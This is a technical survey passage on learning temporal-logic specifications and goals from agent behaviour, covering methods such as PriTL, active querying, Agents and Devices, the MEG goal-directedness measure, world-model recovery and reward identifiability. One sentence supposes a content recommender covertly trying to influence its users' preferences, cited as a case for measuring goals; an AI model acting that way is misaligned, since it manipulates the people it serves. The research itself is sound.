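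The search starts with simple templates without "and" or "or", and adjusts their time limits and regions to increase the gain. It joins the best of them with "and" as long as this adds enough information. If the result covers too few trajectories, the search sets those aside, finds another pattern in the rest, and joins the two patterns with "or". In one test, Xu and colleagues hid two unusual patterns in 100 simulated trajectories, 20 of which contained both. The search found one pattern first, then the other in the remaining 39 trajectories.

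They also applied the method to an agent in an MDP, a robber who wants to reach one of three banks while making a police officer believe that he is heading for another. From 192 trajectories of 100 steps, the search inferred that the robber eventually enters a certain region and stays there for at least 30 steps. It then inferred rules for how the robber responds to the officer's belief, such as "if the robber is in this region and the officer expects him at that bank, he will be in one of these places within two steps".

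An if–then rule is trivially true when its condition never holds. To exclude such rules, the search in *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge* also requires the condition to hold in a large enough share of the observed states. This requirement serves the same purpose as the "support" that Texada reports for rules mined from software logs.

The choice of prior weakens the first result about the robber. The prior treats his position at each step as an independent random draw from the whole grid, as if he could jump anywhere. If the region covered a quarter of the grid, the prior probability of his staying there for any given 30 steps would be about $10^{-18}$. A robber who wandered at random, one cell at a time, would stay there far more often. Some of the apparent information is therefore only that the robber can't jump between distant cells. Xu and colleagues also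 give an algorithm for priors in which each position depends on the previous one, which would avoid this problem, but they did not use it here.

### Wrong labels and wrong readings

All the methods for labelled traces described so far assume that the data are correct. If someone mislabels a trace, the right formula no longer fits the data, and the solver has to find a longer one that makes an exception for that trace. Neider and Roy describe a common remedy, minimising the share of traces that the formula misclassifies. A MaxSAT solver can do this by treating the rules for a proper formula as constraints that must hold and the labels as constraints that should hold as often as possible.

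This treats a trace as entirely right or entirely wrong. A faulty sensor usually spoils only a few readings, so the rest of the trace is still useful. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) therefore replaces each observed trace with a group of traces that might be the true one. The group contains every trace that differs from the observed one in at most $k$ readings, where a reading is the truth value of one proposition at one step. For example, with propositions *a* and *b* and $k = 1$, the group for the two-step trace {*a*}, {*b*} contains that trace and the four that differ from it in one reading.

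A formula fits a good trace if it is true of at least one member of that trace's group, and a bad trace if it is false of at least one member. Suppose the flask robot visits the kitchen and then the office, but the kitchen sensor fails, so the observer records –, –, –, *office*, –. This trace violates the true rule, (¬*office*) U *kitchen*, so an ordinary learner would reject it. With $k = 1$, the trace's group includes –, *kitchen*, –, *office*, –, so the rule still fits.

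Fahim and colleagues also allow a share of the groups to be misclassified, to account for wrong labels. They translate the whole problem into an optimisation over true-or-false variables. They report that their method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than a leading SAT-based learner did when the traces were uncertain.

The observer has to know $k$, and a value that is too high can lead to the wrong formula. Under the paper's problem statement, all four traces in the table above fit the formula *kitchen* when $k = 1$. The robot starts in the corridor every time, so the bad traces already violate the formula, and in each good trace the corridor could be the one wrong reading. Since *kitchen* has size 1, it beats the true rule. Fahim and colleagues constrain the formula's form to make the search efficient, which may exclude some such answers. Preferring traces with fewer changes would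 address the problem more directly.

The groups also grow quickly with $k$. A trace with 20 steps and five propositions has 100 readings, so its group has 101 members for $k = 1$ and 166,751 for $k = 3$.

### Comparing whole policies

A trace can also mislead when every reading is correct, because a good policy can produce a bad trace by chance. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) compare whole policies instead of single traces in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, which has a probability for each next state and no choices left. Their tool, PriTL, takes a set of Markov chains from good policies and another from bad policies, and looks for a short formula that is true of the first set and false of the second.

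The formulas put thresholds on probabilities. In the paper's example, a robot in an office should get coffee, take it to the office and avoid a decoration, but the floor near the coffee machine is slippery. A formula that describes the good policy is

$$\mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.9}\big[\mathsf{F}(\mathit{coffee}\wedge\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{office})\big]\;\wedge\;\mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.9}\big[\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{decoration}\big]$$

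It means that the robot gets coffee and later reaches the office with probability at least 0.9, and that it never touches the decoration with probability at least 0.9.

PriTL searches in three stages. The first enumerates LTL formulas in order of size, building each from smaller ones. It discards redundant formulas, such as F F *p*, which is equivalent to F *p*. It also limits how deeply temporal operators can be nested, because people find formulas with more than about three levels hard to read.

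The second stage looks for a probability threshold that separates the good policies from the bad ones. For each LTL formula, the model checker PRISM calculates the exact probability that each Markov chain satisfies it. If every good policy has a higher probability than every bad one, any value between the two groups works as an "at least" threshold. If every good policy has a lower probability, the threshold is "at most" instead.

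Often no single formula is enough. Suppose PriTL has one good policy and two bad ones, with these made-up probabilities:

| Policy | Coffee, then office | Never touches the decoration |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Bad: goes straight to the office | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Bad: takes a short cut past the decoration | 0.96 | 0.10 |

Neither column has a threshold that separates the good policy from both bad ones. But with a threshold of 0.9, the first column rules out one bad policy and the second rules out the other. The third stage searches for such combinations, using "and" and "or". It treats the search as a version of the set-cover problem, which is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every required element. Here, joining the two conditions with "and" gives the paper's formula.

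Thresholds also help in SlimChance, where an agent satisfies G *good* with probability 0 whether it tries or not. PriTL could instead use X *good*, which has probability 0.01 for an agent that always tries and 0.005 for one that acts at random. A model checker calculates these probabilities exactly, so luck cannot hide the small difference.

Roy, Pote and colleagues tested PriTL on policies from reinforcement learning for a range of tasks and on variants of a probabilistic protocol. They report that it found concise formulas for the differences in both cases. The method suits developers who want to understand their own trained agents, because they have the policies and can model the environment, while someone watching another agent can rarely do either. The formula also depends on which bad policies are supplied, because it describes how the good policies differ from them. If none of the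 bad policies had gone near the decoration, the formula would not have needed to include it.

### Asking which of two formulas is right

A learner doesn't have to wait for an informative trace if it can construct one and ask about it. L*, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues adapted for reward machines, does this but also relies on equivalence queries. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, point out that someone who can't write temporal logic may be unable to answer those. Such a person can still look at a particular run and decide whether it is acceptable. Their learner for finite-trace LTL therefore asks mainly for labels:

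1. Ask the teacher to label a few initial traces.
2. List all the formulas up to a given size and nesting depth that agree with the labels, and take a smallest one as the hypothesis.
3. Pick a rival from the list and look for a trace that satisfies one of the two formulas but not the other.
4. If there is no such trace, the two formulas are equivalent, so drop the rival without asking anything.
5. Otherwise, ask the teacher to label the trace, and remove every formula that gets it wrong. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
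6. Stop when no remaining rival differs from the hypothesis.

In step 3, the learner first tries a set of short traces. If none of them separates the two formulas, it extends a trace one step at a time and keeps track of what must still happen for each formula to be satisfied. For example, take *a* U *b* and F *b*. If neither proposition holds at the first step, *a* U *b* can no longer be satisfied, but F *b* can be if *b* holds later. Adding a second step where *b* holds therefore satisfies only F *b*. This two-step trace separates the formulas, and no shorter trace does.

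Their example is a robot that has to deliver each object before it picks up another:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathit{pickup}\rightarrow\mathsf{X}(\neg\mathit{pickup}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{deliver})\big)$$

At one point, the learner hypothesizes that a delivery follows every pickup, but the rival rule is the true one. The learner shows the user a run with two pickups in a row and then a delivery. The user rejects the run, which eliminates the hypothesis. The learner needed 20 labels to identify the true rule.

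The learner needed only 16 when the user also gave a hint in ordinary language. For example, the learner can ask whether something required is missing or whether events happen in the wrong order. A more detailed answer, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", becomes a partial formula. The learner can use hints to decide which competing formulas to consider first or to restrict the search to formulas that match.

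Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, 16 of them in simulated environments such as an office and a taxi service, where it could only ask about runs that were possible there. A program played the teacher. Each target had five runs, and the number of labels includes ten for the initial traces:

| Version of the learner | Arbitrary traces: correct runs, average labels | Environments: correct runs, average labels |
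|---|---|---|
| Compares all rivals, no hints | 100 of 100, 16.2 | 80 of 80, 12.5 |
| Compares only three rivals per round, no hints | 92 of 100, 15.5 | 40 of 80, 8.7 |
| Compares all rivals, correct hints about the type of problem restrict the search | 100 of 100, 14.6 | 80 of 80, 10.5 |
| Compares all rivals, wrong hints about the type of problem restrict the search | 74 of 100, 13.7 | 43 of 80, 8.8 |

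The first row agrees with a theorem that the learner always ends with a formula equivalent to the target if the target is on the list and the learner compares all rivals. In theory it might need nearly as many labels as there are different formulas. On average it needed about six beyond the initial ten for arbitrary traces, even though the list was built from up to 5.1 million formulas. When the learner compared only three rivals per round, it sometimes stopped too early because all three were rewordings of its hypothesis. Wrong hints did no harm when the learner used them only to order the rivals.

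"Correct" has a weaker meaning in the environments. In the taxi simulation, the learner may return either F *delivered* or F(*picked up* ∧ F *delivered*). The taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, so the two formulas are true of exactly the same possible runs.

Roy and Huang also examined whether random tests can reveal a wrong answer. If a formula agrees with the teacher on $m$ random traces, one can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on at most $3/m$ of such traces, which is 5 per cent for 60 tests. For arbitrary traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong answers from the versions that compared three rivals per round. In the environments, they exposed only 3 of 135. The remaining wrong formulas misjudged at most 0.2 per cent of random runs, because an agent acting at random seldom does anything that would distinguish them from the right ones. An observer therefore has to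 choose runs deliberately to tell such formulas apart.

The learner still assumes that every label is right. A single wrong label would permanently remove the true formula from the list. The learner also needs the target formula's approximate size. Formulas of size 7 took about 8 seconds, but a single run up to size 9 generated 31.4 million candidates, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Roy and Huang leave human teachers and mistaken labels to future work.

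These queries show what the teacher would accept, which may differ from what the observed agent is pursuing. They suit someone who wants to give a robot a task. To learn the goals of an agent already at work, an observer would need to put it in situations where two candidate goals lead to different actions.

### Demonstrations with known safety rules

Sometimes the user can't state the task but knows what the robot must never do. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) uses such prohibitions to limit how far a learner generalises from demonstrations. In the paper's main example, scientists want an underwater robot to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, without touching any coral.

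Their learner produces an automaton with a probability for each transition. Like the heuristic in JIRP, it merges states that seem to play the same role, so that the automaton accepts new traces as well as the demonstrated ones.

Merging two states of an automaton can make it accept an unsafe trace even if every demonstration was safe. Suppose one robot gets wet, dries off and recharges, while another recharges straight away. If the learner merges the state after getting wet with the start state, the automaton accepts a trace in which a robot gets wet and recharges without drying off. If the user has ruled this out, the learner has to keep the two states separate. Watanabe and colleagues apply the safety rules throughout learning instead of correcting the automaton afterwards, so every trace that the finished automaton accepts is safe.

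The rules partly replace bad examples, so nobody has to demonstrate an accident. But they prevent only unsafe mistakes. If the learner wrongly merges "has visited the shipwreck" with "has visited both", the robot may skip the fish without breaking any rule.

The transition probabilities record how the demonstrators preferred to do the task. If eight out of ten went to the shipwreck first, the automaton assigns a higher probability to traces that start there. This preference may conflict with the robot's own costs, since the fish may be much closer. Watanabe and colleagues therefore calculate all the Pareto-efficient combinations of preference and cost and let the user choose one.

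"Reactive synthesis" means constructing a strategy that responds to what happens in the environment. The paper models the fish as a second player that takes turns with the robot and may make any move open to it, whereas an MDP would assign probabilities to its moves. The robot's strategy must complete the task regardless of the fish's moves. This is a stronger guarantee than a high probability of success, but no such strategy exists if the fish can always escape the robot. In tests with mobile robots and robot arms, the learned automata never allowed unsafe behaviour, and the strategies always completed the learned task.

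## Can behaviour show whether an agent has a goal or a model of its world?

The methods described so far look for a specification that fits the behaviour, and they can find one whether or not the agent has a goal. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that turns at every wall satisfies G(*wall* → X *turn*) on every trace. A miner will report this rule, but the rule doesn't show whether the robot has a goal. To test for one, the observer has to compare explanations that involve a goal with ones that don't.

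### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) draws on Dennett's intentional stance to compare two ways of describing a system. A device description gives an output for each input, while an agent description gives a goal and predicts the actions that would serve it. Physics describes a falling stone better than a goal of reaching the ground does, because the goal wouldn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the device description is a huge list of weights, but the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "heat when it is too cold", and the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting", are about equally simple.

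The observer starts with a probability of one half for each kind of description and applies Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{trajectory})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a list of possible goals, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over possible devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agents want to reach one of the balloons and take the best action except for a share of mistakes, which the observer doesn't know in advance. Their devices react only to their last move and to what is in the cell ahead. The table gives the cost of each explanation in nats (minus the natural logarithm of the probability), so lower is better:

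| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
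| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (probability 0.92) |

The result in the fifth row depends on allowing agents to change goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation takes 92.14 nats, more than the other explanation. The last row shows a limit of comparing only two explanations. Treating the 100 moves as random picks from four possible moves takes 100 ln 4 = 138.6 nats, fewer than either explanation, but the comparison doesn't include random movement as a separate option.

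The result also depends on which goals are on the list. A guard who patrols along the walls has a goal, but it isn't one of the four balloons, so this observer would probably call the guard a device.

The method can also make the opposite mistake and classify a device as an agent. Suppose a wind-up toy can only roll to the right, and the only balloon in that direction is at the end of its corridor. The paper's formulas give ten steps with an empty cell ahead a probability of 1/286 under the device explanation and about 1/44 under the agent explanation. The toy therefore counts as an agent with probability 0.87, and a longer corridor would raise that figure. This happens because the agent explanation already implies that the toy will move right towards the balloon, so only its error rate has to be estimated from the data, whereas the device explanation leaves open which of four moves goes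 with an empty cell.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer, whose background knowledge determines which devices and goals are plausible beforehand. An observer who knew about wind-up toys would give this one a higher prior. But no neutral prior gives a definitive answer. If the observer weights each device by the length of the shortest program for it, the agent explanation can outscore the device explanation by at most a fixed amount, because a device's program can include a planner. If the prior also penalizes devices whose programs are slow, nearly everything may look like an agent, because the agent explanation isn't penalized for the time its planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a lower prior for agents.

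### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the extent to which a goal predicts an agent's actions better than random choice does. They describe the goal by a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a policy π in an MDP,

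$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The policy $\pi_\beta$ is the most random one that achieves a given level of expected utility, the same kind of model that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used for formulas. Like their θ, β sets how rational the agent is. The observer uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best, so an agent doesn't have to be competent to count as goal-directed. Multiplying every utility by 2 makes no difference, because the best β is then half as large.

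In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or its right with equal probability and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives exactly the right probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{\ln 2}}{e^{\ln 2}+e^{-\ln 2}}=\frac{2}{2+0.5}=0.8$$

The mouse's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

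When the observer doesn't know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. One of their examples is a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. The observer has to decide which variables the utility function may depend on, and the answer can change completely with that choice. Here the mouse's utility may depend either on whether it gets the cheese or on which side it ends up:

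| Mouse | Utility depends on the cheese | Utility depends on the side |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

The third mouse gets the maximum score because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such an agent a negative score instead. The fourth mouse may be just a clockwork toy, but it looks perfectly goal-directed to an observer who considers its final position.

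MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is most extreme when utility may depend on the actions themselves. Every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, because it is the best way to take exactly those actions. They therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. To avoid the problem, they leave the agent's own actions out of the list of variables. They also interpret the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that the observer left out the variable the agent cares about.

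Leaving out the actions doesn't deal with the clockwork mouse or the thermostat. A thermostat that heats exactly when the room is too cold gets the maximum score, because it keeps the temperature as near its setting as it can. Someone who shares Dennett's view can accept this, since the goal does predict what the thermostat does. Another reply uses a criterion from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who regard a system as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different consequences. An ordinary thermostat would fail this test, because it would keep switching on the heater in the cold even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. A person would soon notice and stop. MacDermott and colleagues leave such tests to future work, but they expect them to help separate true goals from ones that merely fit the situations observed.

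### Cliffs, wind and wide goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one extra square up. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-goal case, a small neural network represented the utility function, and the program adjusted the network and β together to improve the prediction.

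| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Acts at random on 10 per cent of steps | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Acts at random on 50 per cent of steps | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Acts at random on 90 per cent of steps | 0.008 | 0.091 |

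A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the actual reward therefore falls by about half overall as the goal grows, though it doesn't fall at every step. The other column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this policy better than the actual reward does. In the first row, the search found no utility function that scored as well as the actual reward. The program guarantees only a lower bound on the true score, so it can understate how goal-directed an agent is.

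The fifth row is more worrying for an observer trying to identify the goal. This agent pursues the actual reward and acts at random on one step in ten, yet it looks about ten times as goal-directed towards some other utility function. This is probably because MEG's model assumes that mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose. When this agent acts at random, it is as likely to step towards the cliff as in any other direction. Under that assumption, this would be very surprising for a nearly optimal agent, so the model fits the agent as barely rational. Orseau and colleagues' model, in which agents make all mistakes equally often, would fit this agent better. A measure of goal-directedness therefore also tests the observer's assumptions about mistakes.

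MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer state, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the nearer state as towards the outcome. An agent that cares about next week therefore looks goal-directed towards tomorrow, and an observer can detect this without waiting a week. But this also means that MEG can't show whether the agent wants tomorrow's state for its own sake.

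To compute the measure, an observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of behaviour is not enough. The measure also describes only the situations the agent reaches, so two policies that differ only in their first action can get very different scores if that action leads them to different parts of the world.

### Comparing a policy with those that random goals produce

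The previous measures look for a goal that explains the agent. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy is typical of policies that maximise some reward, whatever that reward may be. (This is Dylan Xu, a different researcher from the Xu who worked on reward machines.) They generate policies in three ways:

- **Random policy:** pick an action at random for each state.
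- **Random reward:** give every state or transition a random reward, then find an optimal or nearly optimal policy for it.
- **Sparse reward:** do the same, but with rewards on only some of the states or transitions. The agent may then have to plan many steps ahead to reach one.

A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these procedures, for example

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}$$

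Suppose a robot in a building with two rooms can stay or move to the other room, and each room has a random reward. The best policy is always to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. That room is the left or the right one with probability 1/2 each. There are four deterministic policies, so a random policy matches any given one with probability 1/4. The two policies that settle in one room therefore have $G = 2$. Always staying and always moving both have $G = 0$.

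Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since ten states and four actions give over a million deterministic policies. Xu and Rivera therefore train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two procedures. If the classifier gives a probability $c$ that a policy came from a random reward, then $G = c/(1-c)$, so $c = 0.9$ gives $G = 9$.

Xu and Rivera's main test used 10,000 randomly generated MDPs with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Actions were deterministic, and in every state at least one action left the agent where it was. Xu and Rivera computed reward-maximising policies for half of the MDPs and used random policies for the other half. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy stayed put, followed by the number of other states reachable from the states it visited, and then how long it took to enter a loop. Reward-maximising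 policies stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera connect this with earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues on why optimal policies tend to seek power.

But staying put may be too easy a clue for telling optimal policies from random ones. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, whereas an optimal one has little reason to stay except in a few good states. A policy that always moved to a random different state would also avoid staying put, without having any goal.

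Another test suggests that this is a real problem. Xu and Rivera trained policies with random rewards for a simulated taxi with 500 states and six actions, then trained classifiers on those policies. They also took policies trained on the normal taxi reward and changed them to move in about half of the states where they had stayed put. The classifiers rated the altered policies as more likely than the originals to come from a random reward, although random changes are unlikely to make a policy more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera found this surprising and call these tests inconclusive.

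In the ten-state worlds, the classifiers also could not reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition, although sparsity was meant to capture the simplicity of a goal. With more random transitions, 10,000 random rewards produced almost as many different optimal policies, and no policy came up more than three times. Maximising a reward in such a world leaves hardly any pattern for a classifier to find.

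Xu and Rivera then trained copies of a language model, Llama-2-7B, some with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others with feedback on only one or ten random tokens. These were rough counterparts of dense and sparse rewards. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their internal activations, even after training on a different set of maths problems. The kind of feedback therefore detectably affects those activations, but the experiment doesn't show whether the difference has anything to do with goals.

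### Recovering a world model from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether behaviour can show what an agent knows. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens et al. address the remaining case, finding the world model (the transition probabilities) from a policy and known goals.

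The analysis assumes that the world has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent sees the state fully, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The agent takes instructions in a simple part of linear temporal logic (LTL), such as "eventually reach this state, then take that action, then be in this other state next". An instruction can also join several such sequences with "or". Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every instruction of depth at most $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

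The observer recovers one transition probability at a time by offering the agent a bet. Take the coffee robot, which has a 10 per cent risk of spilling its coffee whenever it moves, and suppose the observer doesn't know the risk:

1. Tell the robot to carry coffee from the kitchen to the corridor $N$ times, going back for more coffee each time.
2. Let it choose between two ways to succeed. If its very first action is "move", it must spill the coffee at most $k$ times. If its first action is "wait", it must spill it more than $k$ times.
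3. Note which action the robot takes first. This reveals which outcome it treats as more likely.
4. Repeat with $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ until the choice switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$". If this happens at $k^*$, estimate the probability as $(k^*-\tfrac12)/N$.

With $N = 100$, the chance of at most 9 spills is 0.45 and the chance of at most 10 is 0.58. A perfect agent therefore switches at $k = 10$, and the observer's estimate is 0.095. If δ is 0.2, the robot could also switch at 9, because at most 9 spills is nearly as likely as more than 9. The estimate would then be 0.085. The robot's first action is enough for the estimate, so the observer doesn't have to watch it carry any coffee.

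Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a transition probability $P$ is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An observer can still recover an accurate model from an agent that often fails, if the agent can handle deep enough instructions. Instructions covering $N$ attempts have a depth of $2N+1$ subgoals, so the coffee example, with 100 attempts, needs 201. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 for an event with probability 0.5 would take 2,500 attempts and a depth of 5,001, even with a perfect agent. Rare events are even harder to estimate. If the robot spilled its coffee one time in a thousand, "no spills in 100 attempts" would be the better bet from the start, and the observer would conclude that it never spills.

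Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can pursue only immediate outcomes, its policy cannot be used to bound any transition probability. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every action is equally good for the next step, whatever the probabilities are.

### What the recovered model means

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and the observer gave them goals based on up to 600 attempts. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the average error was still low when the agents did well on average. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with the fewest attempts to 0.031 with the most. For agents with only 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to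 0.155.

The remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited experience. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps give about 100 observations of each, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03. This is a good sign for the procedure, but these agents were built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't test agents trained without one, for which the theorem would be more surprising.

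One objection is that Richens and colleagues treat a property of the policy as a model in the agent. A very large table listing the right first action for every bet would satisfy the theorem without predicting or planning anything. They partly concede this. They claim that the policy contains the information needed to simulate the world, but not that the agent uses it for planning.

The theorem also requires an agent that accepts new goals and achieves them well, so it doesn't apply to a robot that only ever delivers coffee. The proof needs only a small family of goals, bets like those above, but someone has to be able to offer them to the agent. An observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't easily check that the agent is close to the best possible, because the best possible success rate depends on those probabilities.

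Richens and colleagues offer a variation that avoids the last difficulty. If the agent is close to optimal according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are correct. For the robot that wrongly believes its door code works nine times out of ten, the estimate would be near 0.9, and the observer could attribute the robot's guessing to that mistaken belief.

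### Tests on language-model agents

When an agent built from a language model fails at a goal given in ordinary language, it may lack the ability or may not make full use of the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It defines goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards the goal, and it estimates those abilities from subtasks. For example, a model might average many noisy measurements to get an accurate length when that is its only task, but take a single measurement when the length is one part of a larger job. The poor result would then reflect a lack of goal-directedness rather than a lack of skill. The tasks involve gathering information, making a mental effort and carrying out plans. This approach suits goals that someone has assigned, since the observer needs to know which subtasks matter.

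Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. They had a language-model agent navigate a grid to a goal and compared its moves with optimal policies, varying the grid size, number of obstacles and goal structure. The agent did worse on harder grids, but changes that left the difficulty the same made little difference to its performance, as one would expect of an agent pursuing the goal with limited skill.

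Arghal and colleagues then examined the model's internal activations and found a coarse map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look like mistakes on the real grid may be sensible on the map. When the model reasoned before acting, its activations held less information about the layout and more about the next move. They conclude that behavioural tests alone are not enough to describe how an agent represents and pursues its goals.

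Looking inside a model also leaves uncertainty. To find a map in the activations, researchers usually train a second, smaller model to read it out. Richens and colleagues point out that it can then be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the second model or partly in both. This is a greater concern here because the map was encoded non-linearly, so a weighted sum of the activations would not be enough to read it.

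## How far does behaviour determine the goal?

An observer who has good reason to think that an agent has a goal may still be unable to identify it. There are four separate obstacles:

- Several goals can lead to the same behaviour. A robot that earns 2 for every delivery acts exactly like one that earns 1.
- The observer has only finite data. A robot that turns left at a junction 90 per cent of the time will turn left on its first three visits with probability 0.73, and then looks as if it always does.
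- The agent may be irrational or mistaken. A robot that enters the kitchen may want coffee, or it may want the office and have the wrong map.
- The observer may lack the right propositions. If a robot avoids wet floors and no proposition records whether a floor is wet, no formula can state its rule.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Doubling every reward is harmless, because it makes no difference in any environment. Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

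$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each later state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel. Only the start state's potential has no arrival term to cancel it, so every policy's value changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ and the ranking of policies stays the same.

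Suppose the kitchen has a potential of 5, all other places have 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot now earns an extra 4.5 for entering the kitchen and loses 5 for leaving it. These extra rewards give it no net gain from a visit, although a reader of this reward function would think the robot was supposed to seek out kitchens. If it leaves one step after it arrives, the loss is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which cancels the gain. Staying longer doesn't help, because each extra step there loses 0.5.

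*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes what remains ambiguous about an agent's goal when the observer has unlimited data from one environment. An optimal agent's behaviour shows which actions are best, but not how much worse the others are. If the agent always picks an action worth 1 over alternatives worth 0.9 and −100, the observer never learns which alternative is far worse.

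An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. Under a common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$. With $\beta = 1$, this agent would take the action worth 0.9 nearly half the time and the one worth −100 practically never. If the observer knows $\beta$, only two kinds of change to the reward remain invisible: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Here are three possible rewards for a robot that moves while holding coffee:

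| Reward for a safe move | Reward for a spill | Average with a 10 per cent risk | Average with a 50 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

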